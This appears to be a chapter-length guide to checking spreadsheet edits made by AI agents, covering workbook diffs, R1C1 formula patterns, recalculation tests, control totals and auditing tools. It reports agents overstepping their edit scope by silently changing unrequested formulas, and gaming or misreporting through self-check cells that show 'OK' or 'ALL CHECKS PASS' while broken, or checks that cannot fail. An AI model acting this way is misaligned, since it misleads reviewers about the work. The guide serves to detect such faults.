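*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "co-audit" for any tool that helps a person check an AI model's output. It describes working with AI as a cycle in which the user makes a request, gets a response and audits it. The user may find that the response is right, that it is wrong, or that the request itself was wrong. In the last case, someone editing a workbook should write a new edit scope and return to the baseline, since further patches would mix the old request with the new one.

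One of their spreadsheet prototypes translates the model's code back into plain steps. If the user asks for average monthly sales, it might display "Column sales divided by 12". Someone who knows the column contains quarterly totals can see the mistake without reading any code. Another prototype, ColDeco, splits a calculation into helper columns and groups the rows that behave alike. In a column that should contain people's initials, it separates the rows that produced initials from those that wrongly came out as missing. The user can then inspect a few rows from each group instead of reading the whole column.

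Gordon and colleagues argue that such help is most valuable where errors are costly and hard to see, which is true of most silent changes. They also warn that users may rely too heavily on a checking tool if they don't know which errors it covers. Their paper describes designs but does not measure how many errors people find using those designs.

A simpler approach is to make people answer a question before they accept the agent's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans, and these carried over into the drafts. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth answered none.

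People asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that question. But the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against people who were given no question. An additional analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks gives the opposite result, with accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question and 52% with none. It also reverses the results for the tasks, showing higher accuracy on flawed plans where the raw figures show lower accuracy. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted right answers as wrong, but that is a guess. The experiment does not establish that the assumptions question is better than no question, and the researchers caution that their results may not apply to spreadsheets.

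Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce errors. Reviewers' feeling that they checked carefully is therefore poor evidence that a prompt works. Still, one specific question, such as "Which year's tax rate does this step assume?", takes little time and points the reviewer to something they can look up.

### When step approval is worth its cost

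Approving a step takes time whether or not the step is wrong. Suppose approval takes $c$ minutes, the step has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and the person notices a wrong step with probability $d$. Let $s$ be the average number of minutes saved by catching the error now instead of later, including the cost of cases in which nobody would have caught it later. Approval is worthwhile when:

$$p \cdot d \cdot s > c$$

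If one step in 20 is wrong, the person notices 60% of wrong steps and each approval takes a minute, then $s$ must be more than about 33 minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, but few steps in an ordinary edit would meet such a threshold. Copying an approved formula down a column would not, because software can confirm afterwards that the copies match. Checks that recompute figures during editing can also cover much of the arithmetic.

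The steps worth approving are those that a lot of later work depends on or that nobody can undo, such as choosing the method for a new calculation, changing a definition that other clauses use, or sending the file to the other party. Approving the method early is especially useful for a new block of formulas, because it has no counterpart in the baseline.

Some products already vary the amount of supervision in this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action before it happens. In office files, a similar arrangement would let the agent format cells freely,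 make it pause before changing a shared rate or definition, and deny it access to the baseline.

Step approval also makes sense when someone will have to explain the workbook to a client, an auditor or a court, because better understanding was Pista's clearest benefit. When the agent only needs to change one number in a contract, it takes less work to narrowly limit what it may edit and compare the result with the baseline.

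## Comparing two versions of a workbook

A diff is a computed list of the differences between two versions of a file. A workbook diff can compare the numbers the cells display or the formulas behind them. Comparing only the displayed numbers can miss most of the damage an agent has done.

### One request and three unrequested changes

Suppose cells B2 to B13 hold a company's monthly sales for a year, 100 each, and F1 holds a tax rate of 20%. C2 contains `=B2*$F$1`, copied down to C13, so the tax is 20 each month. Row 14 totals both columns, giving sales of 1,200 and tax of 240.

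A user asks an agent to raise January's sales in B2 to 120. The agent does so but also replaces June's tax formula with the constant 20, makes August's formula refer to July's sales, and shortens the tax total's range so that it leaves out December. The total should now be 244, but it shows 224.

| Cell | Contents before | Contents after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | `100` | `120` | 100 | 120 |
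| C2 | `=B2*$F$1` | `=B2*$F$1` | 20 | 24 |
| C7 | `=B7*$F$1` | `20` | 20 | 20 |
| C9 | `=B9*$F$1` | `=B8*$F$1` | 20 | 20 |
| B14 | `=SUM(B2:B13)` | `=SUM(B2:B13)` | 1,200 | 1,220 |
| C14 | `=SUM(C2:C13)` | `=SUM(C2:C12)` | 240 | 224 |

A value diff lists B2, C2, B14 and C14, but not C7 or C9. The user asked for the change to B2, and the other three listed cells depend on it, so a reader would expect all four to change. An attentive reader would notice that the tax fell although sales rose, but someone who only checks which cells changed would miss this.

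A formula diff compares the contents of each cell. It lists B2, C7, C9 and C14, but only the change to B2 was requested. For the same reason, participants in the first study by Sabouri and colleagues found a prototype insufficient when it only highlighted changed values.

If the reviewer restores only the formula in C14, the total is correct at 244, but June's tax is still a constant and August's still depends on July. Both faults stay invisible until somebody changes the sales for one of those months.

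### How R1C1 notation exposes the odd formula

Excel normally names a cell by its column letter and row number, so correct copies of a formula differ from one another, as `=B2*$F$1` and `=B3*$F$1` do. R1C1 notation uses numbers for both rows and columns. A number in square brackets is a distance from the formula's own cell, and a number without brackets is a fixed row or column. `RC[-1]` means "same row, one column to the left", and `R1C6` means row 1 of column 6, which is `$F$1`. In this notation, all twelve tax formulas become `=RC[-1]*R1C6`.

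The 14 formulas in the original sales sheet reduce to two patterns. After the agent's edit there are 13 formulas and four patterns:

| Pattern | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|
| `=RC[-1]*R1C6` | C2:C13 | C2:C6, C8, C10:C13 |
| `=R[-1]C[-1]*R1C6` | None | C9 |
| `=SUM(R[-12]C:R[-1]C)` | B14:C14 | B14 |
| `=SUM(R[-12]C:R[-2]C)` | None | C14 |

C9 and C14 each have a unique pattern, and C7 is missing from the table because it no longer contains a formula. A list of patterns must therefore also show which cells each pattern covers. Otherwise the list would show no sign of the constant in C7, because ten other cells still contain its old formula.

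The saving grows with the size of the sheet. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) gives an example in which 909 formulas that multiply a price by a quantity become a single line. If an agent changed all 909 in the same way, a reviewer would have one change to read.

Odd formulas often stand out even without an earlier version to compare against. *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire* (O'Beirne, 2014) shows a sheet that adds up four weeks of plays for each of 25 songs. Twenty-three of the totals share one pattern. Of the other two, one subtracts 80 for no visible reason and shows 300 instead of 380, and the other contains `=126`, although the four weeks add up to 153. Inquire, an add-in that comes with some editions of Excel, listed all 151 formulas in the workbook one by one in ordinary notation, which made the two odd ones easy to overlook.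 O'Beirne sells a competing tool that groups formulas by pattern, but anyone can see the difference by comparing the two tools' lists.

A consistent pattern can still be wrong. If the tax formula in C2 had been `=B2*F1`, without dollar signs, every copy would read `=RC[-1]*R[-1]C[3]`. The column would look consistent, but only the first formula would use the tax rate. The change in pattern would show up only in a comparison with the baseline.

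### Lining up sheets, rows and columns

Before software can compare cells, it has to work out which cells in the two versions correspond, and it starts by matching the sheets. Matching them by name fails if the agent has renamed one. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (Hunt, 2009) therefore proposes also recording each sheet's internal name, which stays the same when a user renames the tab.

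Rows and columns are harder to match. If someone inserts a row near the top of a sheet, a comparison by position pairs every later row with the wrong one and reports them all as changed. Most file comparison programs avoid this by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of rows that occurs in both versions in the same order. Suppose the old version has rows for January through April, and the new one has an extra row after February. The longest common subsequence is the four months, so the software reports only one inserted row.

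A standard way to find it is to fill in a table. Let $L(i,j)$ be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first $i$ rows of the old version and the first $j$ rows of the new one, with $L=0$ when either has no rows. Then:

$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if old row } i \text{ matches new row } j\\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The software finds the matching rows by tracing the choices back from the last entry in the table. Comparing two sheets of 10,000 rows requires a table of 100 million entries. *Comparing Spreadsheets* (Meerkerk, 2019) reduces the work by calculating a short numerical fingerprint for every row and column, so that the software can skip unchanged parts.

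Software that compares spreadsheets has to align rows and columns together, because whether two rows match depends on which columns it compares. At each step, *SheetDiff* (Chambers, Erwig and Luckey, 2010) finds the row and the column with the most differences, tries inserting or deleting each, and keeps the option that leaves the two sheets most alike. According to Meerkerk, it sometimes inserts a row and then deletes it, and may never finish. A later method, RowColAlign, extends the longest common subsequence to two dimensions and tolerates a few changed cells in rows that otherwise match.

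RowColAlign's developers tested it against SheetDiff on randomly altered sheets. In the hardest tests, SheetDiff had error rates between 52% and 96%, while RowColAlign made no errors. This is good evidence for RowColAlign, but the test sheets contained no formulas, so the results do not show how well either method finds a wrong reference in a formula.

Another approach matches formulas instead of cells. *Detecting and Predicting Evolution in Spreadsheets* (Jansen, Hermans and Tazelaar, 2018) reduces each version to its distinct R1C1 patterns, then counts how many single-character changes would turn one pattern into another. August's formula in the sales example is four changes away from the original. The method ranks the new formulas by similarity to each old one, and the old formulas by similarity to each new one. It then pairs them using a procedure first devised for assigning students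 to colleges. Unpaired formulas count as added or deleted. This works well for following a model through many versions, but it ignores typed values, so it would not report the change to B2.

### Changes that Excel makes to formulas by itself

Jansen and colleagues point out that inserting one column can alter a thousand formulas, because Excel rewrites each reference to cells that have moved. The formulas still perform the same calculations, so a useful diff should report only the inserted column.

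Microsoft's comparison tool can show or hide "system generated" changes, such as those Excel makes to a formula when a row is deleted. O'Beirne deleted row 9 from a sheet with the total `=SUM(E6:E9)`, and Excel shortened the range to `E6:E8`. The tool reported the deleted row in both settings, but highlighted the formula only when system generated changes were switched on. The shorter view without them is better for a first reading, but if an agent has deleted a row, the reviewer should switch them on and check the totals that used to include that row.

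The opposite case, where references that should change stay the same, is more dangerous. It happens when a script inserts a row with openpyxl. In the small sheet described earlier, the total moved from A6 to A7, but its formula was still `=SUM(A1:A5)`. Once the software has matched the old A6 with the new A7, the two formulas have identical text, so a simple text comparison shows no change.

Comparing formulas in R1C1 notation can't by itself show whether a formula is broken, because the pattern changes whether Excel or openpyxl inserts the row. Excel would have produced `=SUM(R[-6]C:R[-1]C)` in A7, while openpyxl leaves `=SUM(R[-6]C:R[-2]C)`. The comparison tool has to work out what the reference should have become. Old row 5 is now row 6, so the range should end at A6, not A5. A reviewer can test a comparison tool on this seven-row sheet before trusting it with a file that a script has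 edited.

### Comparing more than cells

According to Hunt, two workbooks whose cells contain the same formulas and typed values will give the same results, provided that nothing else differs, such as their macros (small programs stored in the workbook) or named ranges. That proviso is the reason to compare several kinds of content separately:

- typed values and formulas
- calculated results
- names and links to other workbooks
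- validation rules, which limit what people can enter in a cell
- macros
- the visibility of sheets, rows and columns
- formatting

Defined names need particular care because some are hidden. In O'Beirne's song workbook, a hidden name called "Royalty" held a rate of 5%, and the royalty due, €465.35, was exactly 5% of the 9,307 plays. Inquire's list of names omitted it and showed only a broken name, also called "Royalty". If an agent pointed the hidden name to a different rate, the amount the company pays would change without any formula being altered, and someone relying on Inquire's list would not see the change.

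The reviewer should also recalculate a copy of the edited file before comparing values. A file saved by a script may contain no stored results, or old ones, so a value diff could mark every formula cell as changed, or none. The paper *DUET* (2026) includes instructions for an AI model that grades spreadsheet agents. They require the model to check both the formula text and its result, because a formula can look right and still give wrong values.

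Unzipping both workbooks and comparing the XML files directly works poorly because the comparison would be full of differences that mean nothing to the user. Meerkerk explains that Excel can store the same text in different places from one version to the next, and that reordering the sheets can change which file holds which sheet.

### What the available tools compare

Many office workers may already have Microsoft's Spreadsheet Compare. *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare* describes how it displays the two versions side by side, colours each kind of change differently and lists the details below. The comparison includes hidden sheets. In Microsoft's example, someone has entered final fourth-quarter figures, so the annual totals change as expected. One total also changed because someone corrected its formula, which had left out the fourth quarter. As with C14 in the sales example, a legitimate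 change in the result accompanies a change in the formula.

The tick boxes help to separate the two. Guiding Tech's *How to Use Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare to Analyze Excel File Versions* lists separate boxes for entered values, calculated values, formulas, names and macros. Unticking calculated values in the sales example should leave the four cells whose contents changed. The tool also graphs the number of changes of each kind. If the user asked for one new number and the graph shows formula changes, something is wrong.

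Microsoft's *See detailed changes between workbooks by using Spreadsheet Compare* shows that the tool highlights changed lines of macro code in a window. Wichita State University's *Excel* notes that users can export the list of differences but cannot accept or reject them as they can in Word, so they have to make corrections by hand. Microsoft's *Overview of Spreadsheet Compare* says the tool comes only with Microsoft 365 Apps for enterprise, but the company's other guides also list some older professional editions of Office.

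Meerkerk tested ten products on two versions of a small workbook with many kinds of change, then built a prototype called CompareXL to fill the gaps. The table includes the prototype and three of the more capable products. Synkronizer is an Excel add-in, and xltrail is an online version control service:

| Kind of change | Spreadsheet Compare | Synkronizer | xltrail | CompareXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
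| Values and formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inserted rows or columns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inserted sheets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sheets hidden or revealed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rows or columns hidden or revealed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Names | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number formats | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cell comments | No | Yes | No | No |
| Macros | Yes | No | Yes | No |
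| Charts | No | No | No | No |
| Moved cells, reported as a move | No | No | No | No |

The commercial products may have improved since 2019, but the table shows what to check in a tool before relying on it. Of the ten products, only Spreadsheet Compare reported that a sheet had become hidden or visible, so most would have missed the change that Wu and Wu found in all eight easy tasks that Codex failed.

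Meerkerk's test did not cover validation rules. According to O'Beirne, Inquire's analysis report lists the cells that have them, so a reviewer can run the report on both versions and compare the lists. The comparison shows whether a rule has disappeared, but may not show that it has become looser.

None of the tools recognised moved cells. When Meerkerk moved a block of ten cells, the tools reported ten deletions and ten insertions. Sorting a list causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the rows contain only typed-in values, with no formulas, and each row has an identifier such as an invoice number, the reviewer can sort copies of both versions by that identifier before comparing them. Any payment now listed against the wrong person will then appear as a changed value.

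People who are comfortable with a command line can use open-source programs instead. *Diff for Excel* (2012) describes one called ExcelCompare, which writes the differences between two workbooks as plain text that a script can easily search. Many other table diff programs read CSV files, a plain-text format for tables. A CSV export normally contains only the results of formulas, so these programs can produce only a value diff and would miss C7 and C9.

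Someone without a comparison tool can still look for constants where formulas belong. If they entered `=ISFORMULA(C2)` in an empty column of a copy of the sales sheet and copied it down, it would return FALSE beside June and TRUE beside the other months.

### Version control for workbooks

Version control software keeps every saved version of a file and shows what changed between them. Git does this well for plain text, but a workbook is a compressed package whose contents look entirely different after each save. Git can detect that a workbook has changed, but it needs an additional program, which services such as xltrail supply, to identify the changed cells.

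Few spreadsheet users work this way. Meerkerk cites a survey of 180 users in which 64% tracked versions by putting dates or numbers in file names. That makes it easy to compare an agent's edit with the wrong baseline. A performance manager at an insurance company told Meerkerk about a colleague who edited an old copy and uploaded it over the latest version, which was lost.

Automatic histories do not fully replace a saved baseline. *Get Your Spreadsheets Under (Version) Control*, which presents the research prototype SheetGit, says that Excel's own history worked only on Windows and only for files on Microsoft's SharePoint. Excel could also merge newly saved changes into the previous version instead of creating a new one. Excel's version history has since become more widely available, but the approved version should still be a separate file that the agent cannot change.

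### How accurate the tools are

Published tests of accuracy are rare, and none of those described here used edits made by agents. The most informative is Meerkerk's test of CompareXL on real spreadsheets from the energy company Enron. Other researchers had already documented a faulty and a corrected version of these spreadsheets. The prototype correctly reported 29 of the 31 known changes, including all 12 incorrect ranges and all three wrong references.

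In one of the two failures, the prototype did not report a changed link to another workbook. In the other, it reported a changed formula as a changed value. Meerkerk designed the tool so that an empty list of formula changes would guarantee that no formula had changed, and the second failure breaks that guarantee. A reviewer should therefore look at unexpected value changes even when a tool reports no formula changes. The test did not count false alarms, and Meerkerk judged the results of his own tool.

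Comparison tools can be slow or fail to finish on large workbooks. On one with 202 sheets and 1.1 million filled cells, Spreadsheet Compare ran for more than ten minutes and then became unresponsive, while xltrail did not finish. CompareXL took 17 seconds and combined 3,593 changes into ten groups, few enough to read in a few minutes. However, CompareXL exceeded a one-hour limit on three of the 16 large workbooks in Meerkerk's performance test, apparently because the two versions differed so much.

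CompareXL produced some result for 95% of 1,973 other pairs of workbooks, but Meerkerk did not check whether those results were correct. If a comparison crashes or times out, the reviewer has learned nothing about the file and should not treat a lack of reported changes as a pass.

### The order in which to read a diff

Besides listing the places that the request should affect, the reviewer should work out the expected values before opening the diff. *DUET* likewise instructs its AI grader to derive the correct result from the request and the original workbook before looking at the agent's version. In the sales example, an extra 20 in sales at a rate of 20% adds 4 to the tax, so C14 should rise from 240 to 244, and a reviewer who has already worked this out will see immediately that 224 is wrong.

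The diff is then easiest to read in this order:

1. **Changes outside the edit scope.** The request covered the typed value in B2 and the results that depend on it. The formula changes in C7, C9 and C14 are all outside the scope. This step comes first because it requires little knowledge of the subject and may be enough to send the file back.
2. **Formulas that became constants.** C7 is the only one here. These changes come next because the displayed value is often still correct, so no later check of the totals will reveal them.
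3. **Broken formula groups.** The formulas in C2:C13 used to form one block. The edit has split it into five pieces: C2:C6, the constant in C7, C8, the odd formula in C9, and C10:C13. The two totals in row 14 no longer match each other either.
4. **Changes that reach key outputs.** The reviewer follows the remaining changes to the figures that people will use, such as the annual tax in C14, and checks each one against the expected result.

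No experiment seems to have tested this order, but it partly matches the ranking Hunt suggests for software that scores changes by risk. Hunt puts overwriting a formula with a number in the highest category, along with turning a number into text and adding or deleting a sheet, and rates splitting a block of formulas as medium risk. Hunt acknowledges that such scores are subjective, since nobody can say whether three low-risk changes add up to a medium one.

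Hunt also treats sorting as low risk, which is reasonable only if whole rows moved together. The reviewer should treat a partial sort, like the one in Virginia's lottery, as one of the most serious changes on the list.

The first step is less useful when the request is broad. If the user asked the agent to rebuild a forecast or correct every error in a workbook, most changes are within scope. The reviewer then has to rely on the other three steps and on the agent's explanation of why it changed each group of formulas.

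### What a diff cannot show

A requested change can be wrong. If January's sales were 102 but the user mistakenly asked for 120, the diff shows B2 changing from 100 to 120, as requested. Finding the error requires checking the invoice or another original record.

The comparison also doesn't list a change that the agent should have made but didn't. Suppose a summary sheet contains the typed sentence "January sales were 100", which is now false but identical in both versions. Searching the edited workbook for the old figure will find this sentence, but not one that says sales were "the same in every month".

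For the same reason, the diff doesn't show errors that were already in the baseline. If the tax rate had risen to 22% before the agent started, F1 would be wrong in both versions. Comparing the two files also won't show that someone has changed another workbook they link to. The link and the formula stay the same, but the next update brings in a different number.

When the agent adds a column of new formulas, the diff can show that they all follow one pattern, but not whether that pattern calculates what the user needs, so the reviewer has to work out at least one row independently.

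## Testing an edited workbook by changing its inputs

In a recalculation test, the reviewer changes an input in the edited workbook and checks that the outputs change as they should. This shows how the workbook behaves, while a diff lists only what the agent changed in the file. The test exposes faults that don't affect the current totals. For example, a constant that has replaced a formula stays the same when the reviewer changes the tax rate, and a formula with a shifted reference changes with the wrong month's input.

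### Testing the sales sheet

In the sales example, the agent raised January's sales to 120 as requested. It also replaced June's tax formula with the constant 20, based August's tax on July's sales, and left December out of the total in C14.

To test the sheet, the reviewer copies both the edited workbook and the baseline, then types the requested 120 into the copy of the baseline. The two copies now have the same inputs, so the baseline copy gives the correct results. The reviewer makes each change in both copies and undoes it before trying the next. The table shows the total in C14:

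| Change to the inputs | Correct total | Damaged sheet | Damaged sheet after repair of C14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 244 | 224 | 244 |
| Tax rate from 20% to 25% | 305 | 275 | 300 |
| Tax rate from 20% to 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| July's sales from 100 to 200 | 264 | 264 | 284 |
| August's sales from 100 to 200 | 264 | 224 | 244 |
| July's and August's sales both to 200 | 284 | 264 | 284 |

At a rate of 25%, the total should be 305, but the damaged sheet gives 275. After the reviewer repairs C14 to include December, the sheet gives 300, which is still 5 too low. June's tax has stayed at 20 when it should have risen to 25, which shows that C7 contains a constant.

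With the rate back at 20%, raising July's sales in B8 from 100 to 200 should add 20 to the total. It adds 40, because August's formula in C9 also refers to B8.

Before the repair of C14, the same test gives 264, which happens to be correct because August's extra 20 offsets December's missing 20. But the total has risen by 40, from 224, so the reviewer can still detect the fault by checking how much each output changes as well as its final value.

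The reviewer also needs to enter the requested change in the baseline copy. If January's sales were still 100 there, the baseline would give 300 at a rate of 25%. The partly repaired sheet also gives 300, so the reviewer would see a match and might approve it.

### Running the test on a larger workbook

Software developers call this comparison regression testing. In *When, why and how to test spreadsheets*, Pryor (2008) runs it from a third workbook, which has four sheets for each set of inputs. One sheet holds the inputs, two hold the results from each version, and the fourth compares them. A macro copies the inputs into both versions, recalculates both workbooks and collects the results. Pryor finds this practical only if the outputs stay in the same place or there are few of them to compare.

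Spreadsheets are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance, a problem the baseline solves. For this reason, Panko considers trying out input values a poor way to find errors in a new spreadsheet but an attractive one after a modification, when the unaffected results should stay the same. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, also recommends keeping the test cases and rerunning them after every modification. An office that gives an agent the same workbook each month could reuse one set of tests.

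Both versions need a full recalculation first, because a script can leave stored results missing or out of date. *SheetAlign* (2026), a paper on spreadsheet agents, describes recalculating every generated workbook in Excel before comparing it with the reference. In Excel, Ctrl+Alt+F9 recalculates all formulas in the open workbooks, including those not marked for recalculation.

The reviewer should also check that the workbook is set to calculate automatically. Pryor warns about the setting "automatic except tables", which leaves data tables (grids that show how a result varies with an input) out of date without any visible sign. Formulas that use today's date or random numbers can also give different results between runs, so both copies need the same fixed date and random values.

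Computers store many decimal fractions only approximately, so the comparison has to allow for tiny differences. The right tolerance depends on the unit. *SheetAlign* rounds numbers to two decimal places before comparing them, which is reasonable for most amounts of money but would treat tax rates of 20% and 20.4%, stored as 0.2 and 0.204, as equal.

### Choosing the inputs

Zero is a good first choice because the right answer is often obvious. At a discount rate of zero, for example, the present value of a series of payments is their sum. At a tax rate of zero, the sales sheet should show no tax, so even someone without a baseline can see that the remaining 20 is wrong.

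Entering a different value in each row helps expose shifted references. Pryor fills lookup tables with numbers that identify their position, such as 23 for the second row and third column. In the sales sheet, a reviewer could enter 101 for January, 102 for February, up to 112 for December, then set the tax rate to 100%. Each month's tax should then equal its sales figure. Instead, June's tax is 20 rather than 106, August's is 107 rather than 108, and the total is 1,079 rather than 1,278, so this one test exposes all three faults.

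Changing one input at a time works best when testing with ordinary values. If July's and August's sales both rise to 200, the repaired sheet gives the correct total of 284, so the test misses the shifted reference. Some faults appear only when several inputs change together, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Ten inputs with three possible values each have 59,049. Panko suggests choosing values that each represent a whole class, such as one inside a lookup table's range, one at its end and one outside it.

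Formulas with conditions need to be tested with values on both sides of each threshold. The expense warning in Bishop and McDaid's experiment should have appeared above 70,000, but the formula contained 7,000. Entering expenses of 50,000 would have triggered the warning wrongly and exposed the error. The reviewer should also test the threshold itself. *DUET* includes instructions that warn spreadsheet agents against using "less than or equal to" loosely, because it can put a boundary value in the wrong band.

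Extreme but plausible input values can expose structural faults. The criteria in *MBABench-2.0* require a financial model to keep working if, for instance, revenue halves, an asset's useful life triples or the valuation date moves by a year. In one task, agents had to model a company's finances day by day for ten years. Only Claude Cowork with Fable 5.1 answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. A reviewer testing an edit should also try the same values in the baseline, because the fault may predate the edit.

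Panko warns that people tend to choose test values that confirm a spreadsheet is right. One remedy is to start from a possible fault, such as a constant in a column of formulas, and work out which input change would expose it.

### Control totals and balance checks

A control total is a second calculation of a figure that must agree with the first. Pryor recommends building such checks into the workbook, where they run at every recalculation. Examples include checking that row and column totals agree and that percentages add up to 100%.

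In the sales sheet, total tax should equal total sales times the tax rate, so C14 should match the control total `=B14*F1`. After the agent's edit, C14 is 224 and the control total is 244, which reveals the missing month. Once the reviewer repairs C14, both are 244, although two faults remain. Changing the rate to 25% makes them differ again, at 300 and 305. A control total is therefore more useful when the reviewer also changes the inputs, and it can supply the right answer when there is no baseline.

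Other checks of this kind apply to accounts. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and each period's opening cash must equal the previous period's closing cash. Comparing the number of rows and their total with the figures in the accounting system can also reveal a lost invoice or a mistyped amount. None of these checks catches a partial sort or two errors that cancel out.

The checks an agent writes also need testing. *MBABench-2.0* reports dozens of workbooks whose overall status cell could read "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one, the status formula counted cells containing "FAIL" but not errors such as `#VALUE!`. In another, the summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS" although the debt calculation contained `#NAME?` errors.

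Some checks cannot fail. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. A reviewer can test a check by typing an obviously wrong number into a copy of the workbook and seeing whether the check's status changes. Checks already in the baseline are more trustworthy, provided the diff shows that the agent did not alter them.

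### What a recalculation test misses

The test can confirm that the agent preserved the calculation, but not that the calculation suits the business, because an error in both the baseline and the edited sheet produces the same wrong answer in each. For example, if some of the company's sales are exempt from tax, both versions overstate the tax at every rate.

The test also misses changes to any part of a formula that the chosen inputs never trigger. Suppose a formula gives a 10% discount on orders above 1,000 and the agent changes the discount to 5%. Tests with orders of 100 and 200 will show no difference.

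If the user asked for a new method of calculation, some results should differ from the baseline, so the baseline gives the right answers only for the unaffected parts. The reviewer needs an independent calculation or a written description of the method to check the new parts. Pryor warns that tests soon become circular when the spreadsheet's own formulas are the only description of what it should do.

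### Trusting a workbook that an AI model built

This difficulty is greatest when there is no earlier version. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, call the difficulty of trusting a spreadsheet received from a colleague, a student or an AI model the "problem of confidence". They say a reusable spreadsheet must have a separate cell for each input, formulas for all calculations, no typed-in numbers in those formulas, labelled cells, and accurate results. A reader can check the first four requirements by displaying the formulas, but accuracy is much harder to confirm.

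Excel AI performed best in a comparison of five spreadsheet assistants built on ChatGPT and was chosen for closer study. It produced sound workbooks for seven of eight short problems. The eighth asked for the total spent by a man who buys apples every day for a month. The assistant invented plausible prices and quantities and calculated the daily costs correctly, but it entered the costs as constants. It also added a column that multiplied each day's cost by the number of apples again, then totalled that column. The sheet therefore showed a total of about $1,352, although the daily costs add up to about $160.

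A recalculation test exposes this workbook at once. Doubling every price should double the total, but nothing moves, because no formula uses the prices.

In a larger problem, the assistant had to price the construction job mentioned earlier, in which a crew of two builds a wall. Although the prompt told it to use formulas, it first returned a table of correct numbers with no formulas. After a follow-up request, it produced a nearly perfect model. In another attempt, the file needed repair when Excel opened it, and some formulas were wrong or missing. These experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

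Grossman and colleagues warn that simple tests, such as setting all inputs to 0 or all to 1, can reveal certain errors but cannot prove accuracy. The labour cost of the wall shows why. Two workers, eight hours a day for three days, at $10 an hour plus 20% for benefits, cost:

$$2 \times 8 \times 3 \times 10 \times 1.2 = 576$$

If the formula left out the number of workers, it would still return 1 when every input is 1 and 0 when every input is 0. Doubling only the number of workers would expose the omission, because the cost should double but would stay the same.

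### What static analysis looks for

Static analysis tools look for suspicious formulas without changing inputs and without information about the sheet's purpose. Some check whether a formula combines values that belong together. Cheng, for example, describes flagging a formula that adds text to a number.

Unit checkers treat row and column headings as units. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) describes how one of them, UCheck, finds the headings and uses them to test each formula. In a table of fruit sales by month, adding May's apples to May's oranges gives the fruit sold in May. A unit checker would flag a formula that adds May's apples to June's oranges, because the result is neither a monthly total nor a total for one fruit.

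This method depends on recognising the headings. *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information* (2018) gives an example in which UCheck failed to recognise the labels for quarters and departments.

Formula-pattern tools look for a cell that differs from its neighbours, much as a reader can with R1C1 notation. In the sales sheet, they could flag C7 and C9.

### How well people and tools did in trials

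In Aurigemma and Panko's study of 44 student spreadsheets, people working without a tool found 54 of the 97 unplanned errors. Five other students applied Excel's built-in error checker and the program Spreadsheet Professional to the same spreadsheets. These students already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether each tool had flagged them usefully.

Five students judged whether each of two tools had usefully flagged each of 97 errors, making 970 judgments in all. Five of those judgments recorded a useful flag, and all five came from the same student. Even if that student was right every time, the tools usefully flagged at most five of the 97 errors.

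Aurigemma and Panko offer two explanations. First, 84% of the errors were planning errors, which often leave nothing unusual in the formula. Second, they tested only the tools' warnings, not the maps some programs draw to show which cells share a formula.

Other studies gave better results. Warren Anderson also ran 11 tools on the workbook that people had inspected. The tools found 27% of the errors on average, compared with 37% for people. They did best at finding numbers stored as text, which they caught in 82% of cases, compared with 15% for people. They caught an omitted variable in only 18% of cases, compared with 58% for people, and never caught a mistyped number in the data.

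Powell and colleagues audited 50 workbooks from various organisations. Software detected about 80% of the errors they found, including 43% detected with maps of the formulas. But the auditors ran the software first, so manual inspection could add only errors the software had missed, and these short inspections may have missed many planning errors. Overall, the results suggest that tools are good at finding mechanical faults but poor at finding mistakes of judgment.

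For the Dutch study *Auditing spreadsheets: With or without a tool?*, researchers interviewed eight auditors from one large firm after showing them a presentation of PerfectXL, a tool that was still unfinished. The study did not compare auditors working with and without a tool. One of the researchers had founded the company that developed PerfectXL.

Five of the eight auditors liked the tool's diagrams of how a spreadsheet fits together, but only three were positive about its risk warnings. One auditor said of the colour coding, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." The researchers recognised that an auditor with this attitude might stop checking when the tool reports no risks. The study shows what auditors want from a tool, but not whether a tool helps them find more errors.

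### Later tools and the link with AI models

*ExceLint* (2019) presents a pattern-based tool that found 62.1% of the formula errors in a set of test workbooks. Its average precision (the share of flags that were correct), adjusted for lucky guesses, was 63.7%, compared with 19.6% for an earlier tool, CUSTODES. ExceLint flagged nothing in 33 of 70 cases, and 22 of those 33 had no formula errors.

CUSTODES scored low partly because the later study counted only clear errors. Its developers, who counted suspicious patterns, had reported a precision of 62% on the same workbooks. *ExceLint* also reports that constants in place of formulas were common but rarely made a calculation wrong, although they can still cause errors later.

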